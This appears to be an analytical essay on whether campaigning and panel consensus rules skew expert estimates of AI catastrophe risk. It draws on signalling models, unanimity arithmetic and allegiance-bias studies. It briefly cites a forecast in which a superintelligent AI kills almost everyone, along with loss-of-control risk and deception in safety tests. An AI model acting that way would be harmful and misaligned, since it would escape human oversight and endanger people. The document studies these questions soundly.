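# Do Advocacy and Consensus Pressures Bias Expert Assessments of AI Risk?

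## What would count as bias in an assessment of AI risk

Governments deciding what to do about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on specialists to judge the evidence. Some of these specialists also campaign, by signing open letters, lobbying legislators or running organisations that want AI development to slow down. The largest assessments come from international panels, whose members look for statements they can all accept. Campaigning and the search for agreement could each skew the assessments, and critics disagree about which direction.

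Some critics think campaigners inflate the risk. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticizes *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast with one ending in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the extinction story on everyone else. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that many AI risks are real but thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest how inflation could arise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI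 can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief. They add that among safety researchers, a high "p(doom)" (a person's own probability that AI ends in catastrophe) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. These are reasons to expect inflated estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure the inflation.

Other critics think governments hear too little about the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, says that worried people soften their message, especially in policy work. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner with an elected official where the other guests' boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three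 years. This is one anecdote, from an organisation that wants people to speak more boldly. Climate science offers a precedent for panels understating a risk. *Climate change prediction* (2012) found that scientists had leaned towards the less alarming estimates.

Both complaints could be right at once. An expert might privately overestimate the risk because everyone in the same office does, and still give a senator a much milder assessment.

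### Assessments with no track record to check

Expert assessments of AI risk take several forms. The simplest are personal probabilities, which had spread into general public debate by September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* collects these numbers and flags people who lead or co-founded frontier AI companies. It warns that definitions of "doom" and time horizons vary, so two numbers on the list may not measure the same thing. Surveys ask many researchers the same question, but researchers choose whether to reply, and the wording affects their answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of one large survey objected to its funding links and the framing of its questions. Companies that build AI also report on the risks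 of their own models, and they have better access to the evidence than anyone else but an obvious interest in the answer.

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also campaigns about AI risk, chaired the report. The UN has a separate forty-member panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published a preliminary report in July 2026. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

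No AI catastrophe on the scale at issue has happened, so nobody can check an estimate of its probability by counting past cases, as they could with an insurer's figure for car accidents. There is no reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, lists candidates with reasons for and against each. One is the set of other things that people have argued could cause extinction. The probabilities that the Global Challenges Foundation gave for various such causes run from zero to 0.056%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 0.00539% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.000365%. Even if this class is the right one, the estimate therefore differs by a factor of about fifteen depending on which average is used. A reason for using the class is that the case for AI risk also rests largely on intuitive argument. A reason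 against is that an AI that pursues goals may do more damage than an accident would.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that an estimate based on deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low probability of extinction. But that estimate would describe current technology, not the future systems that worry people.

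Some sceptics conclude that any probability given for AI risk is meaningless, but their standard seems too strict. Two speakers recorded in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, hold that a valid probability requires prior occurrences and a known mechanism. Davila Montenegro (2026) notes in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that researchers can still investigate mechanisms, test components and ask experts for their judgement, provided that a forecaster lays out the assumptions and explains which observations would change the forecast. Still, with no observed frequency to compare estimates against, neither an estimate of 20% nor one of 0.1% can be called biased because of its size alone.

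### Bias, advocacy and consensus pressure

Bias here means a systematic error in one direction, as opposed to random error or disagreement. If ten experts' estimates scatter evenly around the truth, the group has no bias, even though each expert may be badly wrong. If two experts estimate a risk at 1% and 20%, their disagreement alone does not show which of them is biased, if either is.

Advocacy means publicly trying to bring about a policy or a change in behaviour, for example by signing open letters, lobbying or leading a campaign group. It includes lobbying against AI regulation as well as campaigning for a pause in AI development. Calling someone an advocate doesn't imply that they are right or wrong.

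Consensus pressure is any rule, norm or incentive that pushes members of a group towards a statement all can accept. A formal requirement of unanimity is the clearest example, but a chair's wish to meet a deadline also counts. Such pressure causes bias only if it consistently moves the result in one direction. If a panel trims its highest and lowest estimates equally, it loses information, but its central estimate may not change.

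### Why advocates might give higher estimates

Suppose that people who campaign about AI risk give higher estimates than people who do not. Three causal stories would produce that pattern.

In one, the high estimate comes first and causes the advocacy. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is a recent case. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recounts that after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he worried that AI could kill everyone, and then founded an institute.

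Advocacy can also raise an expert's estimate of the risk. A person who has taken a public side may read selectively, spend time with allies and find it hard to back down. Gowers, for example, accepted Tsimerman's invitation to join the institute's scientific advisory panel without knowing how much to worry, and only then decided to think the question through. Serving on an advisory panel is much less than campaigning, and nothing suggests that it changed Gowers' mind. But membership could influence a conclusion that someone reaches after joining, whereas it could not have influenced Tsimerman's original worry.

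The remaining possibility is that something else, such as expertise or social circle, causes both the advocacy and the estimate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found a gap between groups that fits all three explanations. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation) tended to agree less, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the safety literature, but the same correlation would appear if worried people sought out that literature, or if people picked up both the term and the worry from their friends.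 Safety researchers also made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

When experts become advocates because of their risk estimates, advocacy hasn't distorted those estimates. It can still badly skew a panel through a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins them rather than from what membership does to people. Consider a hypothetical field of 100 experts who all report honestly. Sixty put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, thirty at 5% and ten at 30%, for an average of 5.1%. Suppose that one in twenty of the least worried group campaigns, one in five of the middle group and eight in ten of the most worried. Those 17 campaigners have an average estimate of about 16%, so a panel made up of them would report about three times the average for the whole field. A panel that excluded campaigners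 would report too low a figure, since the remaining 83 experts average 2.9%.

Whether 16% or 5.1% is closer to the truth depends on why these experts differ. If the differences are noise, the whole field is the better guide and the panel of campaigners is biased. But the campaigners may be closer if the ten most worried people have studied something the others have not.

### Four tests

The most direct test of bias is to compare projections with later outcomes. If a group's projections repeatedly miss in the same direction, the group is biased, whatever its members intended. For AI, this test works on near-term claims, such as what systems will be able to do by a given date. It cannot work on extinction, because nobody would be left to check the projections.

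A good record on ordinary questions also doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of AI risk are unbiased. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment in the essay AI as Normal Technology. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, which overstates some probabilities by orders of magnitude. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two forecast different sets of events, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under a logarithmic scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, each would have to make on the order of a trillion.

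These figures depend heavily on the set-up. If F and G answered the same questions, which would remove chance differences between their question sets, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. That is laborious but possible, so "undetectable" overstates the problem. The lack of a reference class is the harder obstacle, because a forecaster who judges rare floods well may have no special insight into AI.

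**Comparing interested and disinterested assessors on the same evidence** shows whether a stake in the answer goes with a different answer. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, uses a loose version of this test in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, arguing that experts outside the big AI companies are as worried as those inside. Alexander adds that Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, was discussing the destruction of humanity by superintelligence in 2013, before the company existed. Both points count against the theory that companies invented the danger to sell products or win favourable regulation, but a commercial interest or a public reputation could still have later kept the worry high or pushed it down.

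It is also hard to say who is disinterested. Alexander counts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as independent, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Alexander's list of people who left AI companies includes the researcher Paul Christiano, who according to Axios had joined OpenAI's board a month before. An academic campaigner or sceptic may own no shares but still have a public position to defend. The groups also usually see different evidence, because company staff work with models that outsiders cannot examine. If the groups' assessments differ, we cannot tell from the difference alone which group is wrong.

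Randomly assigning people to argue for or against the claim that AI is dangerous can show whether taking a side changes their judgement, because prior beliefs, friends and expertise could not explain a systematic difference between the groups afterwards. Field tried something similar on a very small scale, giving each respondent one of four short readings at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but there was no clear effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 20 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a modest shift. Reading a text for five minutes is also a poor substitute for advocacy. Experimenters can ask people to argue a case for an afternoon but cannot assign them to ten years of campaigning, so this kind of test cannot show how much taking a side changes judgement over a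 real career.

**Inspecting how a text was agreed** is the test best suited to panels. It covers drafts, voting rules, records of dissent and declarations of interest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council could amend the panel's report by a two-thirds majority and add footnotes with dissenting opinions. Unanimity lets a single member veto a sentence, whereas blocking one under a two-thirds rule takes more than a third of the votes. The council would bring political legitimacy, but its power to revise the language could also expose the report to political pressure.

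Readers can check a panel's process for bias only if the panel discloses it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel has not explained how it decides on content when its members disagree. Even full minutes would show only where pressure could have affected members' estimates. To measure its effect, someone would have to record those estimates privately before the discussion began.

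### Estimates, wording, topics and tails

A panel's assessment can be biased in its wording as well as in its numbers. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the UN panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones and finds that it drops any mention of where a system's objectives come from. Salvaggio attributes this partly to Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, and to Bengio's concern with existential risk. The comparison establishes that the text differs, but it cannot establish who wanted the change or why.

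Bias can also enter through the choice of topics. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel gives prominence to catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems in much less depth, an emphasis that matches the research agendas of some prominent members. They do not question anyone's integrity, but they argue that unless the panel explains how it ranked its topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgement or merely who happened to be on the panel.

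Unlikely but extreme outcomes, known as the tails, need separate attention because a fair central estimate can hide them. Suppose nine members of a panel put the probability of some disaster at 1% and the tenth puts it at 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 3.9%. All ten might sign a statement describing the disaster as "unlikely", and a government reading it would not learn that one member put the probability at 30%.

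These leanings can point in different directions. Critics say the UN panel gives too much space to catastrophe, but Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reports that the panel also warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI in September 2026. A panel could devote its longest chapter to loss of control (a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system), yet describe the risk in the mildest words that every member would accept and omit the highest estimate any member gave. That panel would seem alarmist to a reader who judged by page count and timid to the member whose estimate was omitted.

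## Models of how advocacy and agreement rules change what experts report

An assessment can be too high or too low even if nobody lies or reasons badly. Economists and philosophers have modeled several ways this could happen, mostly with stock analysts, business managers and toxicologists in mind. These models cannot be used to estimate how large the effects are for AI, but they do predict the direction of the effects, and some of those predictions are not obvious.

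### An advocate whose motive everyone knows

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an expert who knows something a decision-maker does not, and whose preferred decision differs somewhat from the decision-maker's. The expert sends a message and the decision-maker acts on it. Neither sending a message nor lying carries a penalty, so economists call this "cheap talk".

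Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, solves a simple model of advocacy. The severity of a risk, m, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the expert sees it. A government then chooses a level of response, y, and suffers a loss of (y − m)², so it wants the response to match the severity. The expert's loss is (y − m − b)², so the expert wants the government to act as if the severity were higher by b. For example, b = 0.1 would describe a fairly mild campaigner.

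Exact honest reports cannot last under these conditions. If the government believed every figure, an expert who saw 0.4 would report 0.5. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, the expert would start reporting 0.6, and eventually the figures would mean nothing. But a coarse message can survive. Suppose the expert says "low" when the severity is below some boundary a, and "high" when it is above. The government's best response is the midpoint of whichever interval it hears about, so either a/2 or (1 + a)/2. An expert who sees a severity of exactly a must find these two responses equally good, since otherwise the expert would want to move the boundary. The response this expert would like best, a + b, therefore has to lie halfway between them:

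a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. The government responds with 0.15 when it hears "low" and 0.65 when it hears "high". An expert at the boundary would prefer a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

The reports do not bias the government's response on average. It hears "low" 30% of the time and responds with 0.15, and hears "high" 70% of the time and responds with 0.65, so its average response is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, equal to the average severity. But it loses detail, so its response has a mean squared error of 0.031, compared with zero under honest reports and 0.083 with no report.

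The expert is also worse off, with an average loss across all severities of about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the government could count on honest reports. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes more generally that with losses of this form both sides prefer the more informative outcome. A campaigner in this model would therefore gain from committing to honest reports in advance, for example by publishing a method before seeing the data.

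The expert conveys less information as the conflict of interest, b, grows. The expert can sustain N different messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, which allows seven messages at b = 0.01 and two at b = 0.1. From b = 0.25 upwards, only one message is possible and the government learns nothing. Each interval is also wider than the one below it by 4b, so an expert who wants more alarm can be fairly precise when reassuring people but only vague when warning them. The reverse is true for a lobbyist who wants a weaker response. At b = −0.1, the boundary between the two messages moves to 0.7, and the reassuring message covers most of the scale.

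Real people seem to be more honest than this model implies. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports laboratory experiments in which less information got through when the two sides' interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but senders consistently revealed more than the theory implies. The subjects were not career campaigners, but the result suggests that the model's loss of detail is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

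### An advocate whose motive is hidden

The government in this example knows b and corrects for it, but some audiences don't. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007), a share α of the audience takes every report literally, while the rest understand the expert's motive. An expert who cares about the audience's average response reports the true value plus b/α.

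Suppose a hazard will kill 3,000 people, the expert wants a response suited to 4,000, and half the audience is credulous. The expert reports 5,000. The sceptical half infers the true figure of 3,000 and the credulous half acts on 5,000, so the average response suits 4,000, as the expert wanted. If only a tenth of the audience were credulous, the expert would have to report 13,000 to get the same result. Wider scepticism therefore leads the expert to exaggerate more, which misleads the remaining credulous people further.

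This calculation needs a quantity with no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1. An expert has little room to inflate a probability that is already high, so reports near the top of the scale would bunch together. The central finding still seems relevant to AI: an expert's campaigning will mislead readers in the direction the expert wants unless they know about it and can discount for it. That is an argument for declarations of interest. Kartik and colleagues argue similarly for rules separating banks' research departments from their investment arms, which would protect naive investors without affecting sophisticated ones.

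An audience can also be sophisticated and still unsure which kind of expert it is listening to. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives a model of this. A risk is either real or not, with equal probability, and an expert has evidence that is right with probability γ. With probability λ the expert is honest. Otherwise the expert is biased and always warns. On hearing a warning, a rational government should believe the risk is real with probability

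(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

If the evidence is right 80% of the time and the government thinks the expert has a 50% chance of being honest, a warning raises the government's belief to 0.6. The same warning from an expert known to be honest would raise it to 0.8. A reassurance lowers it to 0.2, because only honest experts ever reassure. The government hears reassurance a quarter of the time, so its average belief is still 0.5 and it has no overall bias. But it gives empty warnings too much credit and honest warnings too little. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken 2003) finds a parallel result for stock analysts, whom investors suspect of optimism. Honest analysts can credibly convey bad news under certain conditions, but they can never credibly convey good news. If officials suspect AI experts of alarmism, honest experts would instead have trouble credibly conveying bad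 news.

### Honest experts who fear looking biased

Morris is mainly concerned with how this suspicion affects honest experts. With the same numbers, if honest experts report truthfully and biased ones always warn, the government's belief that an expert is honest falls from 50% to 44% after a correct warning and to 17% after a false alarm. If the expert reassures the government instead, it becomes certain that they are honest, even if disaster follows.

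An honest expert who hopes to be useful again therefore has a reason to understate the risk. This is true even if the expert cares only about the quality of future decisions. If the concern for reputation is strong enough, honest experts stop warning, biased experts gain nothing by warning, and messages no longer carry information. Morris also finds that concern for reputation makes biased experts more careful and helps decision-makers find out who is biased. Either the harms or these benefits can be larger, depending on the model's parameters.

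This would explain MIRI's complaint that worried people soften their message in front of officials. But the direction depends on which bias the audience suspects. If legislators suspected experts of working for AI companies, the same incentive would push an honest expert to sound more worried. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, also find circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the provocative position to protect their reputations. So Morris's mechanism is a reason to expect distorted reports, but not necessarily ones that understate the risk.

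### Unequal costs of error

Even an expert who isn't trying to influence an audience has to decide which mistakes to risk. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this makes value judgements part of a scientist's work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist has to judge whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the argument to earlier stages of research. Douglas takes the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel and uses it to mean the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

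The effect on a reported number is easy to calculate. Suppose an expert has to give a single figure for the yearly cost of some hazard, and that each billion dollars of understatement does three times as much harm as each billion of overstatement. Raising the figure slightly does one unit of harm if the truth lies below it and prevents three units if the truth lies above it. It is worth raising the figure until the truth is three times as likely to lie below as above, which is the 75th percentile of the expert's beliefs. In general the best figure, r, satisfies

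probability that the truth is below r = c(under) / [c(under) + c(over)],

where the two c's are the costs per unit of understating and overstating. Here that is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

Suppose an expert considers every figure from zero to $100 billion equally likely. If each dollar of underestimate is three times as bad for the expert as a dollar of overestimate, the best report is the 75th percentile, or $75 billion. If overestimates are three times as bad instead, perhaps because colleagues remember false alarms and forget missed warnings, the best report is the 25th percentile, or $25 billion. Two experts with the same evidence and beliefs would then give figures that differ by a factor of three, and an outsider might well conclude that they disagreed about the science.

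The same reasoning applies to a warning that gives no probability. If missing a real danger is three times as bad as a false alarm, an expert should warn once the probability of danger passes 25%, but if the false alarm is three times as bad, only once it passes 75%. An expert who reports a probability should give the same number in both cases, because the probability doesn't depend on which error is worse.

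These reports may be sensible as decisions, but they are biased in one direction as estimates of the middle of the expert's beliefs. This matters if the reader does not know what the expert was doing. An official who takes the $75 billion for a central estimate and then adds a safety margin is adding caution to a figure that already includes it.

Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, two philosophers whom Douglas answers, held that scientists should leave such costs to the people who use the science. That works well in the example, where the expert can report the whole range from zero to $100 billion and let the government choose a point in it. Douglas replies that scientists have too much authority to ignore the foreseeable results of their errors. I think the more damaging reply is that some choices never reach the government.

 

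Douglas uses the example of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin in 1978. Pathologists classified the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. Many growths were borderline. A pathologist who calls them all harmless will understate the danger, and one who calls them all malignant will overstate it, but a regulator sees only the final count. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have fully solved the problem, because the higher doses left visible liver damage. Scientists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. Countries that assumed it does allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

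People who assess AI systems face similar choices, such as whether an ambiguous answer in a safety test counts as deception. Reporting full probability distributions would stop the unequal harms of different errors from affecting the last step of an assessment, but not these earlier steps. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Still, Douglas is explicit that wanting something to be true is a bad reason for thinking it true.

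### Selection without any change of mind

A simple formula gives the gap that selection creates between advocates and their colleagues. Suppose experts' risk estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the most worried fifth become advocates. The top share p of a normal distribution averages φ(z)/p standard deviations above the overall mean, where z is the cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve there. For the top fifth, z is 0.84 and φ(z) is 0.28, so the advocates average 0.28/0.2 = 1.4 standard deviations above the overall mean, and everyone else averages 0.35 below it.

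Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe tend to bunch near zero with a long upper tail, so it makes more sense to apply the bell curve to the logarithm of the odds. If the typical expert's estimate is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by three, the typical advocate would say about 20% and the typical non-advocate about 3.5%.

That assumes worry alone decides who campaigns, but temperament, free time and employers' rules matter too. If the correlation between a person's estimate and their inclination to campaign is 0.5, the advocates' lead halves to 0.7 standard deviations, and the typical advocate says about 10%, which is still double the typical estimate among all experts.

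Selection into advocacy can happen at both ends of the range of opinion. If the least worried fifth of experts lobby against regulation, a panel drawn equally from advocates on both sides will match the field's average, but its members' estimates will have a standard deviation about 1.5 times as large. A balanced panel of advocates is therefore not a substitute for a representative panel, especially if its members then have to agree on a text.

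### What a unanimity rule does to a number

Suppose ten experts, chosen at random from the whole field, must all accept a sentence of the form "the risk is at least x". Each accepts it only if x is no higher than their own estimate, so the highest x they would all accept is the lowest estimate in the group. If estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. With the odds used above, a group whose typical member says 5% would agree on "at least 1%".

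If the sentence is instead "the risk is at most x", the least worried members have no objection and the most worried member sets the limit, so x rises to 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 22%. The same ten people under the same rule can therefore seem complacent or alarmed, depending on which sentence they publish. If they publish both, their range runs from 1% to 22% and, on the log odds scale, is correctly centred on the mean.

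Larger panels would agree only on a wider range. With forty members, the size of the UN's panel on AI, the two limits would lie on average 2.16 standard deviations from the mean, and the range would run from about 0.5% to 36%. A two-thirds rule would give a much narrower range, since seven of ten members would accept "at least 3.4%" and seven would accept "at most 7.4%". Assessors should therefore state which rule they used, because "consensus" can refer to different rules. In the 1990 review of the dioxin slides, seven pathologists could not readily agree, so they voted, and the published account described four votes out of seven as consensus.

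These figures assume that members hold fixed estimates and vote according to them. Discussion may bring the estimates closer together, and a member may accept a sentence they consider slightly wrong in return for a concession elsewhere. But a member with an agenda can reject sentences they privately believe.

Requiring unanimity by itself produces vagueness. This can look like understatement when a report leads with its lower bounds, because readers can easily take "at least 1%" in a summary to mean "about 1%". A panel can also understate a risk by leaving out what its members dispute. Suppose a panel is adding up the damage from three hazards. Members agree on 10 units for each of the first two, but their estimates for the third range from 0 to 50. If they leave out the third, they publish a total of 20, which in effect counts that hazard as zero. Using the midpoint of their range, 25, would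 give a total of 45. Climate assessors faced this problem with disputed ice-sheet losses, which they left out of a projected range for sea-level rise.

Omissions can also raise the total. If a panel's members cannot agree on how well a safeguard will work and leave it out, the risk looks higher than most of them believe it is. Whether omissions make a report too mild or too alarming depends on whether members disagree more about dangers or about safeguards.

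### Agreement without a rule

Experts may also converge when no rule requires it. In Scharfstein and Stein's model (*Herd Behavior and Investment*, 1990), managers who worry about their reputations can rationally copy one another's investments and ignore substantial private information, although this is bad for society. The model assumes that able managers tend to receive similar evidence while less able ones receive noise, so a manager who agrees with a colleague looks more able. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding does not depend on this assumption, except in degenerate cases.

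Herding makes agreement look like much stronger evidence than it is. If ten experts, each right 70% of the time on a question that starts at even odds, independently say that a risk is low, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copied the first, the odds are 7 to 3. A government could not tell these cases apart from the ten signatures alone. The first speaker determines the group's view, so herding creates no bias on average unless the same sort of person always opens the discussion.

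Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found that forecasters who work alone also shade their forecasts towards the prior mean (what people expected beforehand) if they want to seem well informed and their audience assumes they are honest. Suppose everyone expects 100 serious AI incidents next year, but one forecaster has private evidence pointing to 300. Giving the two figures equal weight, the forecaster honestly expects 200. But an audience that hears "200" will infer that the private evidence pointed to 300. The forecaster would rather seem to have had evidence pointing to 200, the outcome they think most likely, so they report 150, as an honest forecaster with that evidence would.

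An audience that understands this will stop taking forecasts literally, and the forecasts then become imprecise rather than shaded, much as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Competition can have the opposite effect. In a contest where only the best forecast wins a prize, forecasters exaggerate their differences because a winner who agreed with everyone else would have to share the credit. A commentator who hopes to become famous for correctly predicting an AI catastrophe, or for correctly dismissing the possibility, has a similar incentive.

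Herding pulls experts' estimates towards what their audience expects. It can raise estimates in an office where colleagues treat a high p(doom) as a sign of commitment, and lower them in a ministry where officials regard extinction as science fiction.

The mechanisms leave different traces, though some of the traces overlap:

| Mechanism | Predicted direction | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy with a known motive | None on average, but detail is lost | Broad categories, broadest on the side the expert favours |
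| Advocacy with a hidden motive | Towards the advocate's goal among trusting readers | Trusting and wary readers respond differently to the same report |
| Fear of looking biased | Away from the bias the audience suspects | Experts' public statements change with the audience |
| Unequal costs of error | Up if missed dangers cost more, down if false alarms do | Single figures differ although full probability distributions match |
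| Selection | Up among those who campaign for precaution, down among those who campaign against it | The gap existed before anyone became an advocate |
| Unanimity | Wider ranges; down if lower bounds lead or disputed hazards drop out | Published limits match the panel's most extreme private estimates |
| Reputational herding | Towards the expected answer or the first speaker | Public estimates lie closer together than private ones |

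## Experiments and comparisons on experts who have taken a side

In most economic models of advocacy, the expert knows the truth and slants the report. Critics of AI campaigners often suspect a less deliberate bias, where people who take up a cause begin to read the evidence differently. The best experiment on this comes from forensic psychology, where experts judge how dangerous offenders are.

### Forensic experts assigned to a side by chance

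Records of real trials cannot show whether working for one side changes an expert's judgement, because lawyers choose their witnesses. Prosecutors look for psychologists who tend to see high risk, and defence lawyers for those who tend to see low risk. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the psychologist Daniel Murrie devised an elaborate deception to avoid this problem.

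In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders. The experts first attended a free workshop on two standard scoring instruments. They returned some weeks later, and each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence. They all then scored the same four files.

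On one instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, the expert rates 20 traits, such as lack of remorse, from 0 to 2. The other, the Static-99R, has ten mostly factual items, such as the offender's age and number of previous sex offences. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was larger on the psychopathy checklist, which relies more on the expert's judgement, and reached 0.85 standard deviations for one offender. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would outscore a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

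Selection cannot explain this gap, because the experts were randomly assigned to lawyers. Some experts are surely harsher than others by temperament, but the harsh ones were equally likely to end up on either side. The two groups also read identical files, so their averages could not both be right, and at least one group was biased.

The experiment had no neutral group of experts working for a judge, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts moved up, the defence's experts moved down, or both. Murrie and colleagues also claim an allegiance effect only among "some" experts, and there could be an average gap even if many of them did not move at all.

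According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the participants did not see themselves as biased, even after Murrie and Boccaccini sent them their scores for comparison. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, said that colleagues recognise the problem in the profession but sincerely believe it does not apply to them. An AI expert's honest assurance that campaigning has not affected their judgement is therefore weak evidence either way.

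Forensic psychologists also select themselves into cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, a survey of 206 forensic psychologists, found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases, but also more likely to refuse capital cases altogether. Supporters were more willing to take capital cases from anyone. So the experts on opposing sides of a capital trial may already differ before lawyers hire them, and may then move further apart once they have a side.

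### Researchers who believe in the treatment they test

Reviewers have compared scientists who chose different theories, though nobody has randomly assigned scientists to a theory for the length of a career. Psychotherapy is a good field for this comparison because the people who run a trial have often invented, taught or practised one of the therapies being tested.

Munder and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies). The average correlation between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and how well it did in their trials was 0.26, so allegiance accounted for about 7% of the variation in results. If half the researchers favoured each of two therapies, this correlation would put the two camps' average results a little over half a standard deviation apart, slightly less than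 the largest gap among Murrie's experts.

Researchers may favour a therapy because it works. For this reason, Leykin and DeRubeis warned in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (2009) against treating an association between researchers' allegiance and their results as proof of bias. Tsimerman's career change raises the same problem for AI, since his worry came before the institute.

Munder and colleagues had addressed this in an earlier paper, *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (2012). They looked only at trials comparing one version of trauma-focused therapy with another, which they assumed were about equally effective. If researchers merely favored the therapies that work better, their allegiance should not have predicted the results of these trials. Across 29 comparisons, it still explained 12% of the variation in results.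 This is fairly good evidence that allegiance distorts results somewhat, although it depends on the therapies being equivalent, and a researcher devoted to one version may deliver it better.

The 2013 overview also found that reviewers who already believed that allegiance biases research reported stronger associations between allegiance and results. People who study bias in experts, including experts on AI, take sides too.

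### Money and the choice of comparison

A similar pattern appears with financial interests in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

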